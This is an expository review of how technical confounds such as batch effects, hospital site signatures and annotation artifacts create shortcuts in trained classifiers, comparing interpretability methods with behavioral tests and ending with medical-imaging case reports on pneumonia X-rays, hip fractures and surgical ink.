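# Detecting technical confounds in trained models: interpretability compared with behavioral tests

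## Technical confounds and why held-out accuracy misses them

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to assign labels. Its developers collect cases (X-rays, tissue samples, pairs of sentences), label each one, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. They usually also run a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the collection before training and score the finished model on it. A high score shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, but not what it learned from them.

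That gap matters when the collection contains a technical confound, a trace of how people collected, processed or labelled the data that predicts the label but isn't part of the intended signal. The intended signal is what the model should learn, such as the pathology in a scan, the biology in a sample or the meaning of a sentence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by a confound, a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, rather than by the intended signal, the shape of the animal.

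A confound that a trained model uses is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Other researchers speak of spurious correlations or of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender complain that the researchers who use each term mostly cite one another.

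Researchers use two kinds of methods to look for shortcuts that a held-out test misses. Interpretability methods analyse the numbers inside the model, while behavioral tests use only its inputs and outputs.

### Batch effects, site signatures and annotation artifacts

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples caused by when, where or how someone processed them. For example, if a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, everyone who steps on it appears two kilos heavier than they are. *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data* lists machines, instruments, environmental conditions and the staff who handle the samples as causes in the laboratory. A batch effect becomes a confound when the batches line up with the label, for instance when a laboratory runs all the patients' samples in March and all the healthy volunteers' in June. Bridgeford, Powell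 and colleagues (2025) explain in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* that this overlap limits anyone's ability to tell real signals from spurious ones. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes clinical studies in which batch and disease coincided perfectly. Models trained on the data reached high accuracy, but researchers eventually abandoned both the data and the conclusions as useless.

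A site signature consists of the traces of scanner, staining, settings and workflow that identify where an image comes from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) describe the sources of these signatures in microscope slides of tumours in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. A hospital freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, and each method leaves its own marks. Colour depends on the stain's recipe and how long it acts. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification. Howard and colleagues also include real differences between the patients each centre treats, so a site signature is partly biological, and a model that uses it may also learn some medically relevant information.

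A technical signature can also arise within a single hospital. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, name hospital workflow as one origin of shortcuts. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell the two departments apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the machine was correlated with the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they went through the images by hand.

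An annotation artifact is a surface pattern that annotators leave in text and that predicts the label. The classic case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. To contradict it, a worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of them. Enough workers used negation this way that negation words predicted contradiction, while vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" predicted that the hypothesis follows. A simple text classifier that never received the premise labelled 67% of the items in one benchmark correctly, while always giving the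 most common label would have scored 34%.

Large language models still benefit from such cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight of them on new items that none could have seen in training. With all nouns removed, every model kept more of its performance on items in the style of MultiNLI, one of the crowd-written benchmarks, than on items written without the familiar cues.

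### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A supplies 500 chest scans, 450 of them positive for a disease, and hospital B supplies another 500, 50 of them positive. Each scan has a small tag in the corner that identifies the hospital.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that uses only the tag would classify every scan from A as positive and every scan from B as negative, and it would be right on 450 + 450 = 900 of the 1,000 scans. A random fifth of the pool, held out before training, has roughly the same proportions, so the classifier would score about 90% there too, and a larger held-out set would only make that estimate more precise.

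Accuracy depends on the cutoff between a positive and a negative answer, so medical studies tend to report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients a model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags as the cutoff changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, which is also how *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) writes it. A tie counts as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

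The pool contains 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a positive and a negative scan. In 450 × 450 = 202,500 of them, the positive scan comes from A and the negative one from B, and the tag reader ranks them correctly. In 45,000 pairs, both scans come from the same hospital and tie. The tag reader ranks the other 2,500 incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (202,500 + 22,500) / 250,000 = 0.90.

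Within hospital A, every scan has the same tag and therefore gets the same score, so all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5. The same is true within hospital B. Accuracy is misleading here because the classifier labels all of A's scans positive and is still right about 90% of the time, since 90% of them are positive. At a third hospital, whose tag matches neither A's nor B's, the classifier cannot use the tag to predict the label and performs at chance, with an AUC of 0.5.

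Suppose also that a rival model ignores the tag, bases its predictions on the lungs, and is right 85% of the time at any hospital. It scores lower on the held-out test than the model that uses the tag, which gets 90%. A developer who chooses between them by held-out score will reject the one that works at any hospital. Delzer and Bender note that, in practice, the splits developers use to select and test models often contain the same correlations as the training data, so the score stays high in every check until the model is used somewhere new. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, lowers the held-out score, because the model has learned quirks of individual training cases.

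Something similar happened with real data. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Sorting the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained on one hospital's images had scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively, at the same hospital. Pooling therefore raised the overall score with almost no improvement within either hospital. The pooled network scored 0.815 at a third institution, in Indiana, so unlike the tag reader it had learned something about pneumonia, but the difference between the first two hospitals inflated its overall score.

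To test whether the difference in disease rates was the cause, the same researchers drew artificial cohorts of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. Changing the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH raised the held-out AUC to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana AUC to 0.641.

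The arithmetic extends to any number of sources. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derive the AUC of a predictor that gives every case the positive rate of its source. Write Pₖ and Nₖ for the positives and negatives from source k, and P and N for the totals. Then

AUC = ( Σ Pⱼ Nₖ over pairs where source j has the higher rate + ½ Σ Pⱼ Nₖ over pairs with equal rates ) / (P N),

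where a source also pairs with itself. The two hospitals give 0.90. Five collections of recordings for detecting depression from speech, with rates between 11% and 52%, give 0.697 before anyone has listened to a second of audio. Polak and colleagues warn against treating this number as a ceiling on what a model can score, or subtracting it from a model's result. It measures how much a shortcut would pay. Whether a given model takes it is a separate matter.

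### Correlated, encoded, relied on

Discussions of confounds often conflate three claims: that the confound correlates with the label, that the model encodes it, and that the model relies on it. Correlation is a property of the data, so a table like the one above is enough to establish it. A model encodes a confound if someone can recover it from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. A model relies on a confound if its output changes when the confound changes and everything else stays fixed.

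*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a short proof that a model can encode a variable without relying on it. If the activations carry two quantities, M and Z, and the classifier uses only Z, a second program can recover M from the activations, yet P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂)) for any two values, where "do" means that an experimenter sets M by hand. For example, a network might have one internal number for the hospital and one for the cloudiness of the lungs, with a last layer that multiplies the hospital number by zero. Anyone who inspects the activations can identify the hospital every time, but swapping the hospital tags doesn't change any diagnosis.

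Trained networks can encode information without using it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. The property could still be recovered from the activations. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The inference was easiest to read at layer 8, but altering it there did not change the output, while the same alteration past the middle of the network did. This result rests on one model and 28 base conversations. In medicine, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites tests on clinical tasks in which models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always cause unfair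 predictions. The usual way to check whether a model uses the information is to remove or change it and see whether the later computation changes as expected, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

In the speech recordings, the last claim, that the models rely on the confound, is much harder to establish than the other two. We know from the 0.697 that the collection a recording belongs to correlates with depression. The speech models also clearly encode the collection, since a simple classifier identified it correctly 97.5% to 99.8% of the time from six different representations of the audio. To test reliance, Polak and colleagues first compared held-out scores from the pool (AUC 0.629 to 0.725) with scores on a collection left out of training (0.434 to 0.475, slightly worse than chance). Differences in language or recording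 conditions could also produce such a gap, so they discarded speakers until each collection had the same rate of depression. For one representation, the gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.023, whereas discarding about as many speakers while keeping the original rates left it at 0.209. This is good evidence that the unequal rates contributed to the shortcut, but it is indirect, because nobody changed the traces of origin in a recording while holding the speech constant.

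### Methods that look inside the model

Attribution takes a model and one input, and returns a score for each part of the input that says how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over an image, the scores form a saliency map. The simplest version is the input gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output F changes as pixel i changes slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

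IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the flat function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′). For the tag reader, the method would assign all of the credit to the corner of the scan.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as the hospital it came from, from the model's activations. In Belinkov's notation, f is the model, fₗ(x) its activations at layer l, and the probe g maps fₗ(x) to the property z. The probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe can memorise its own training data. One control retrains the probe on shuffled labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the original.

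Concept scores measure how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines by example. The user supplies a few dozen pictures of the concept (scans with a tag, for instance) and a set of random pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations and take the direction v perpendicular to its boundary. The sensitivity of class k for input x is S(x) = ∇hₖ(fₗ(x)) · v, the rate at which the class score hₖ rises as the activations fₗ(x) move in the concept's direction. The concept score is the fraction of inputs of that class with S(x) > 0. Because it ignores the size of S(x), a weak but consistent influence can score 1. Random pictures also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep only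 concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to approximate a model's activations on each input as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary: a ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where a is the activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the strengths s are zero. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and decides what it stands for. Probes and concept scores require someone to name a suspected confound beforehand, whereas an SAE might find a "hospital A" feature that nobody was looking for. However, Hu and colleagues point out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of the activations, and that individual features can change between training runs.

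Influence rankings order a model's training examples by their estimated effect on one prediction, which is roughly how much the prediction would change if the example had been left out. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this effect exactly, but that usually takes far too much computation, so the method estimates it. If the scans that most support a positive prediction all come from hospital A and have little else in common, the model may be relying on something specific to that hospital.

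### Behavioral tests

An external test scores the model on labelled cases from a source that contributed nothing to training, and that score can be compared with the held-out one. Where no outside data exist, Howard and colleagues propose a modified form of cross-validation as a substitute. Cross-validation ordinarily splits a dataset at random into parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. They instead keep all slides from one site in the same part, and use an optimisation procedure to keep the mix of labels similar across parts. External tests are still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173.

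Subgroup tests use a record of the confound for each held-out case to score the model separately on each group. The choice of groups matters. The tag reader scores 90% at both hospitals, but splitting the scans by label as well shows that it gets every negative scan from A and every positive scan from B wrong. Those are only 100 of the 1,000 scans, and there would be fewer with a stronger confound. If nobody recorded the confound, a second model can sometimes replace the record. Gururangan and colleagues called a test item easy if their classifier got it right without seeing the premise and hard if it did not, then scored stronger models separately on each set.

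A counterfactual edit alters the suspected confound in an input and leaves the intended signal in place. Comparing the model's outputs on the original and edited versions directly tests whether it relies on the confound. For example, a tester can paste A's tag over B's on a scan from B and check whether the diagnosis changes. A tag is easy to replace, but a site signature is harder to edit because it may fill the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from the NIH into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some programs search for the smallest change that would flip a model's decision, and a person then judges whether that change affected the disease or the tag.

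Partial-input tests remove the intended signal and measure how much performance remains. The tester blanks out the lungs, drops the premise or deletes the nouns, and the score should fall to chance if only the missing part mattered. Training a new classifier on the remaining input, as in the test without the premise, measures how much useful information that input contains for any model. Running the original model on it measures how well that particular model can use the information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the original models and found that damaged input pushes some language models towards giving one answer to almost everything, which lowers their accuracy even when useful information remains. With the nouns removed from MultiNLI, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% after correction for this bias.

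## What each kind of test can establish in principle

Two models that give the same answer to every case in a held-out test get the same score, even if they reach their answers differently. Suppose that in some data source, every scan with hospital A's tag in the corner shows the disease and every scan with hospital B's tag shows healthy lungs. Let c(x) be 1 if scan x has A's tag and 0 if it has B's, and let s(x) be 1 if the lungs are diseased and 0 if they are healthy. The tag reader computes c(x), and a lung reader computes s(x). Since c(x) = s(x) on every scan the source can produce, the two models have the same accuracy, AUC and subgroup scores.

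A real confound c usually agrees with the signal s on most examples, but not all. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 10,000 held-out scans, and the correct label always follows s.

| | Correct on the 9,900 scans where c and s agree | Correct on the 100 scans where they disagree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung reader | 9,900 | 100 | 100% |
| Tag reader | 9,900 | 0 | 99% |

Overall accuracy differs by only one point, and a developer who has trained only the tag reader will see 99% and probably be satisfied. But the lung reader gets all 100 discordant scans right, while the tag reader gets them all wrong. Most trained models would fall somewhere in between, because they use both the lungs and the tag to some extent. Discordant scans can also be too rare to appear in a test set. If c and s disagree on one scan in a thousand, a random test set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)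 of containing none.

A behavioral test therefore needs discordant inputs. Researchers can find these with subgroup or external tests, or create them with counterfactual edits. An external test doesn't require anyone to name the confound beforehand, but a drop in the score doesn't identify the cause. An edited scan may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may then respond to the strangeness of the edit.

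Internal analysis might not need discordant inputs, because the tag reader and the lung reader do different arithmetic even on a scan where they agree. In a simple enough model, an analyst could see that the tag reader multiplies every pixel outside the corner by zero. Nobody can read a network with millions of weights that directly, so analysts use methods that summarise it. Some of these methods are closer to behavioral tests than they look. Integrated gradients, for example, runs the model on artificial images between the baseline and the scan. Its scores depend only on how the output varies with the input, so two models that compute the same function in different ways get the same scores.

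### Impossibility theorems for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large family of methods, using attribution scores to predict whether changing the tag would change the answer can be no better than random guessing. Yet people tend to interpret a high score for the tag as a prediction that the answer would change.

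The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average baseline output if there are many baseline inputs. Linearity means, roughly, that when a model is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores. Integrated gradients meets both conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features to the input. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, flexible enough that a model's behaviour near one input does little to constrain its behaviour elsewhere, and neural networks easily meet this requirement.

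An example with a single feature shows the problem. Let x be the brightness of a patch in the corner of the scan, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Model f rises steadily, with f(x) = x/2. Model g rises to a peak and then falls, with g(x) = 2x up to x = 1 and g(x) = 3 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2. Because the patch is the only feature, a complete method has to give it a score of 1 in both cases. But brightening the patch to 2.1 raises the output of f to 1.05 and lowers the output of g to 0.9, and you can't tell from the score alone which will happen. The same problem can arise with many features, since a model can be a sum of such curves, one per feature, and integrated gradients then gives each feature the score of its own curve.

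Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a hypothesis test, in which a user decides from the scores whether the model responds in a certain way when a feature changes near the input. Any decision rule has a sensitivity (how often it detects the response when it is present) and a specificity (how often it correctly reports that the response is absent). They show that, in the worst case over the class of models, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The result covers the search for spurious features as well as other common uses of attribution. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't establish how often the scores mislead users about the networks people actually train.

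Several methods don't meet the theorem's conditions, including the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies). Bilodeau and colleagues leave open the case of a version of SHAP that fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the rest. A method the theorem doesn't cover may still be unreliable for finding confounds. For example, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but swapping one hospital's tag for another's is a larger change.

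The proposed remedy for an interpretability method is to define the task concretely and then run the model many times. To learn whether a classifier uses a watermark, a tester can replace only the watermark's pixels with random ones and record the outputs. If at least 5% of the possible replacements would change the answer, the chance that 100 random replacements all leave it unchanged is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This remedy is a behavioral test, at least when somebody already suspects the watermark.

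*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests that the problem is not limited to contorted models like g. It gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions that requires only one group of correlated features. It also proposes scoring whole groups of features, which avoids the problem. This matters for site signatures, where no single pixel deserves much credit.

Correlated features also cause problems for rankings of how much a model uses each feature. If the tag and the lungs nearly always agree, a developer who trains the same network twice may get one model that uses mostly the tag and another, equally accurate, that uses mostly the lungs. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for one model and the lungs first for the other, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must put the two features in some order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked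 proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models disagree in this way. For a hospital that wants to check one particular model, stability is the property to give up, so a retrained model needs a new check.

### Plausible findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons and deliberately not corrected for their number, to show that this can produce false positives.

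*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It collects studies in which attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain.

The paper's own experiments use probes. In one, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing. But the same probes, trained on 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights, gave results statistically indistinguishable from those for the real model at every layer. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the real model's middle layers did better than the random copies. This is because much of the information is already in the words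 themselves and is preserved by random layers, so a probe's success in recovering it is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

The proposed remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative. Analysts run the same method on the real network and on B alternative networks that lack the mechanism in question, then compute

p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

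If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/101, or just under 1%. Twenty networks are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold. Which comparison network to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. Resetting a single block of layers tests what that block contributes, and comparing the model with a partly trained copy shows what later training added.

A probe that identifies the hospital from a model's activations also needs to be run on networks with random weights, because they may well pass the hospital tag along too. If the probe did better on the trained model, that would show that training made the hospital easier to read from the activations. If it didn't, the model's final layer might still use hospital information that came straight from the input. The comparison can therefore help establish what a model has learned to encode, but not what it relies on.

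### Interventions on a model's internals

Analysts can also change a model's activations and see how the output changes. This is often a more direct test of reliance, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Switching off one node at a time can miss a shortcut if the network has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose the input is a hospital tag. Setting either node to 0 by itself doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the tag. An analyst might therefore conclude that neither node matters, although the output depends only on the tag. Looking for the smallest explanation that reproduces the output doesn't settle the matter, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally small. Setting A to 1 when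 the tag is 0 rules out "B alone", because the output becomes 1 and "B alone" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A alone". In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

An intervention can also suggest that a model relies on a variable when it does not. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a technique that searches for a direction in the activations that behaves like a hypothesised variable. The analyst replaces the value along that direction for one input with the value from another, then checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The paper shows that the search can find a direction that passes this test by combining two directions that are unrelated in the model.

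A hospital version of their thought experiment about grammar starts with a model that diagnoses from the lungs alone. We add one number to its activations, which is −1 for a scan from hospital A and 1 for a scan from B. Nothing in the model uses this number, so the output stays the same for every possible input. A second number controls the diagnosis, which is positive when that number is above 0. A healthy patient's scan might have the pair (−1, −0.5) if it came from A and (1, −0.5) if it came from B. The analyst then intervenes along the diagonal between the two numbers, where a scan's value is the sum of its pair, −1.5 for the scan from A and 0.5 for the scan from B. To give the scan from A the other scan's value, the analyst adds 1 to both of its numbers. The pair becomes (0, 0.5), and the diagnosis flips to positive. Coming from hospital B therefore seems to make the model diagnose disease,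 although the hospital number has no effect on its output. Editing the tag on the original scan wouldn't produce this illusion, because the model would process the edited scan normally and give the same diagnosis.

The illusion also occurs in trained models. Sutter and colleagues invented a false rule of English, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, and found an intervention under which a small language model, Pythia-1B, appeared to follow it. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with an internal variable for carrying the one. Swapping values along the direction they found changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. They call this strong evidence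 that the model doesn't need those dimensions for addition, but not conclusive evidence, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

A further check compares the direction along which the inputs differ with the direction along which the output changes. In the false cases, the two were roughly perpendicular. In a genuine case, ordinary subject-verb agreement, they could line up. Sutter and colleagues consider their made-up grammar rule harmless because no researcher would seriously propose it. The danger is greater with technical confounds, because "the hospital drives the diagnosis" is the hypothesis an analyst sets out to test.

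### Why a model's internals cannot identify a confound on their own

Even a perfect account of which features a model uses would not show whether those features are confounds. An analysis might prove that a classifier bases its diagnosis on a pale band at the bottom of the chest X-ray. The band could be fluid around the lungs, in which case the model has learned a real sign of disease, or the edge of a lead apron that one hospital drapes over its sickest patients, in which case it has learned a shortcut. The pixels, labels and trained weights could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about how the images were produced, which can't be found by inspecting the network.

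*ZIN* (2022) proves that training data pooled from several environments is not enough to identify which features are spurious. For any joint distribution of inputs and labels in the pooled data, one can construct a different process that produces the same distribution but in which different features are spurious. A record of which environment each case came from can make it possible to identify them.

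A feature's role in the model can be just as ambiguous. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label but help a model remove noise from a feature that does. In its simplest example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is unrelated noise. The best model recovers Y exactly by adding X₁ and X₂, so it gives the noise as much weight as the informative feature.

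A hospital tag can also be a suppressor. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are sick, and hospital B's machine records every lung 20 units too dark.

| Lung reading | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 60 | 40 |
| Healthy | 40 | 20 |

A reading of 40 means healthy at hospital A and sick at hospital B. A good model adds 20 to readings with B's tag, classifies everything above 50 as sick, and is always right. The tag doesn't predict the disease, and the model uses it only to correct for the machine. Many of the tests described so far would still flag this model. Attribution can give the tag a high score, and removing the tag lowers the accuracy. Replacing B's tag with A's on a sick patient's scan changes the diagnosis to healthy, but if the patient had actually gone to hospital A, the reading would have changed too, and the diagnosis would have stayed the same.

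Haufe and colleagues list integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that when a model relies on a suspicious feature, someone still has to find out whether the feature is a confound, a cause or effect of the condition, or a suppressor, and that the answer depends on how the data were generated. In the example, a table of disease rates by hospital would be enough to show that the tag is not a confound. To test the machine's influence, an edit would have to change everything the other machine would have changed, not just the tag.

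The same limit applies to methods that try to separate biology from technical noise in a model's activations. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistent representations, which stay nearly the same when the model is retrained, from correct ones, which match the real factors behind the data. The paper proves consistency with few assumptions about the data, but proving correctness requires assumptions about how the data arose.

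They applied the idea to a large model of cell microscopy images, in which batch effects can hide the result of switching off a gene. They rescaled the model's activations and then rotated them until the coordinates were as statistically independent as possible. For the gene MTOR, they trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones. On plates left out of training, the classifiers' average AUC was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after rescaling and 0.705 after the rotation. This suggests that the method separates some of the biology from the batch effects, although testing it required the laboratory's record of the plates. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the underlying factors are independent, which is false when batch and disease coincide.

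## Case reports from medical imaging

Researchers have documented shortcuts in models that interpret X-rays, photographs of skin, brain scans and tissue slides. Behavioral tests provided the strongest evidence in nearly all of these cases. When researchers also used interpretability methods, the methods mostly helped them decide which part of the image to test.

### Pneumonia and hip fractures

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks are an early example. The first sign of a problem was that they performed worse in external tests. A network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there but 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there but 0.717 at the NIH. The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's.

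Activation maps, a type of saliency map, score each region of an image by the evidence it provides for one answer, in this case the hospital. The corners scored especially high, and some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps describe the network that identified hospitals, so they show that the token could serve as a shortcut, but not that the network that diagnosed pneumonia used it. The experiment with artificial cohorts provided evidence that the pneumonia network relied on the site signature as a whole, but nobody tested the token separately.

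The external test could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. The Indiana collection contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the pooled network's AUC of 0.815 there had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885.

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same image features, they also predicted five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case, all better than chance. They identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. A model given only the hospital-process records, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fractures better than the image model did, with an AUC of 0.89.

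To test whether the image model relied on these variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set instead of the images. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and paired them with fracture-free X-rays from similar patients in similar circumstances. If a scanner is equally common in both groups, recognising it no longer helps a model tell them apart.

| Variables used to choose the controls | AUC of the image model |
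|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The last result is statistically indistinguishable from random guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model was predicting fractures indirectly, through variables associated with them. Some of these variables aren't technical confounds; a recent fall, for example, is a good reason to suspect a fracture. The table doesn't cleanly separate technical confounds from the other variables, because matching on patient variables also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners.

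The model was fairly crude. It reduced the activations of a network trained on everyday photographs to ten numbers per X-ray and fitted a simple classifier to those. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the first ten components of variation in the activations, which shows that the network strongly encoded the scanner. The researchers also shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased the finer signs of a fracture.

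The same test on an earlier model from Adelaide, which zoomed in on the hip joint and kept a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, gave an AUC of 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the model may still rely on a hidden shortcut, but the result shows that a model can pass this kind of test. Matching only on age and sex would not have been enough to distinguish the two models, because the Mount Sinai model also passed that version of the test. Inspecting the activations would not have been enough either, because a network can encode the scanner without using it.

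### Surgical ink and rulers

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, then drew on the skin and photographed the same lesions again. Using real ink for this counterfactual edit avoided the unnatural traces that digital editing can leave.

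The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma when the skin was unmarked, and 58 when it was marked with ink. Cropping the ink out of the marked photographs reduced the number to 3. Since that is fewer than for unmarked skin, either something else around the lesions also caused errors, or the closer view helped the network.

Ink raised the melanoma scores enough that the usual cutoff no longer worked, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles. Heat maps based on the input gradient also highlighted the ink. The experiment shows that the model relied on ink, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training data.

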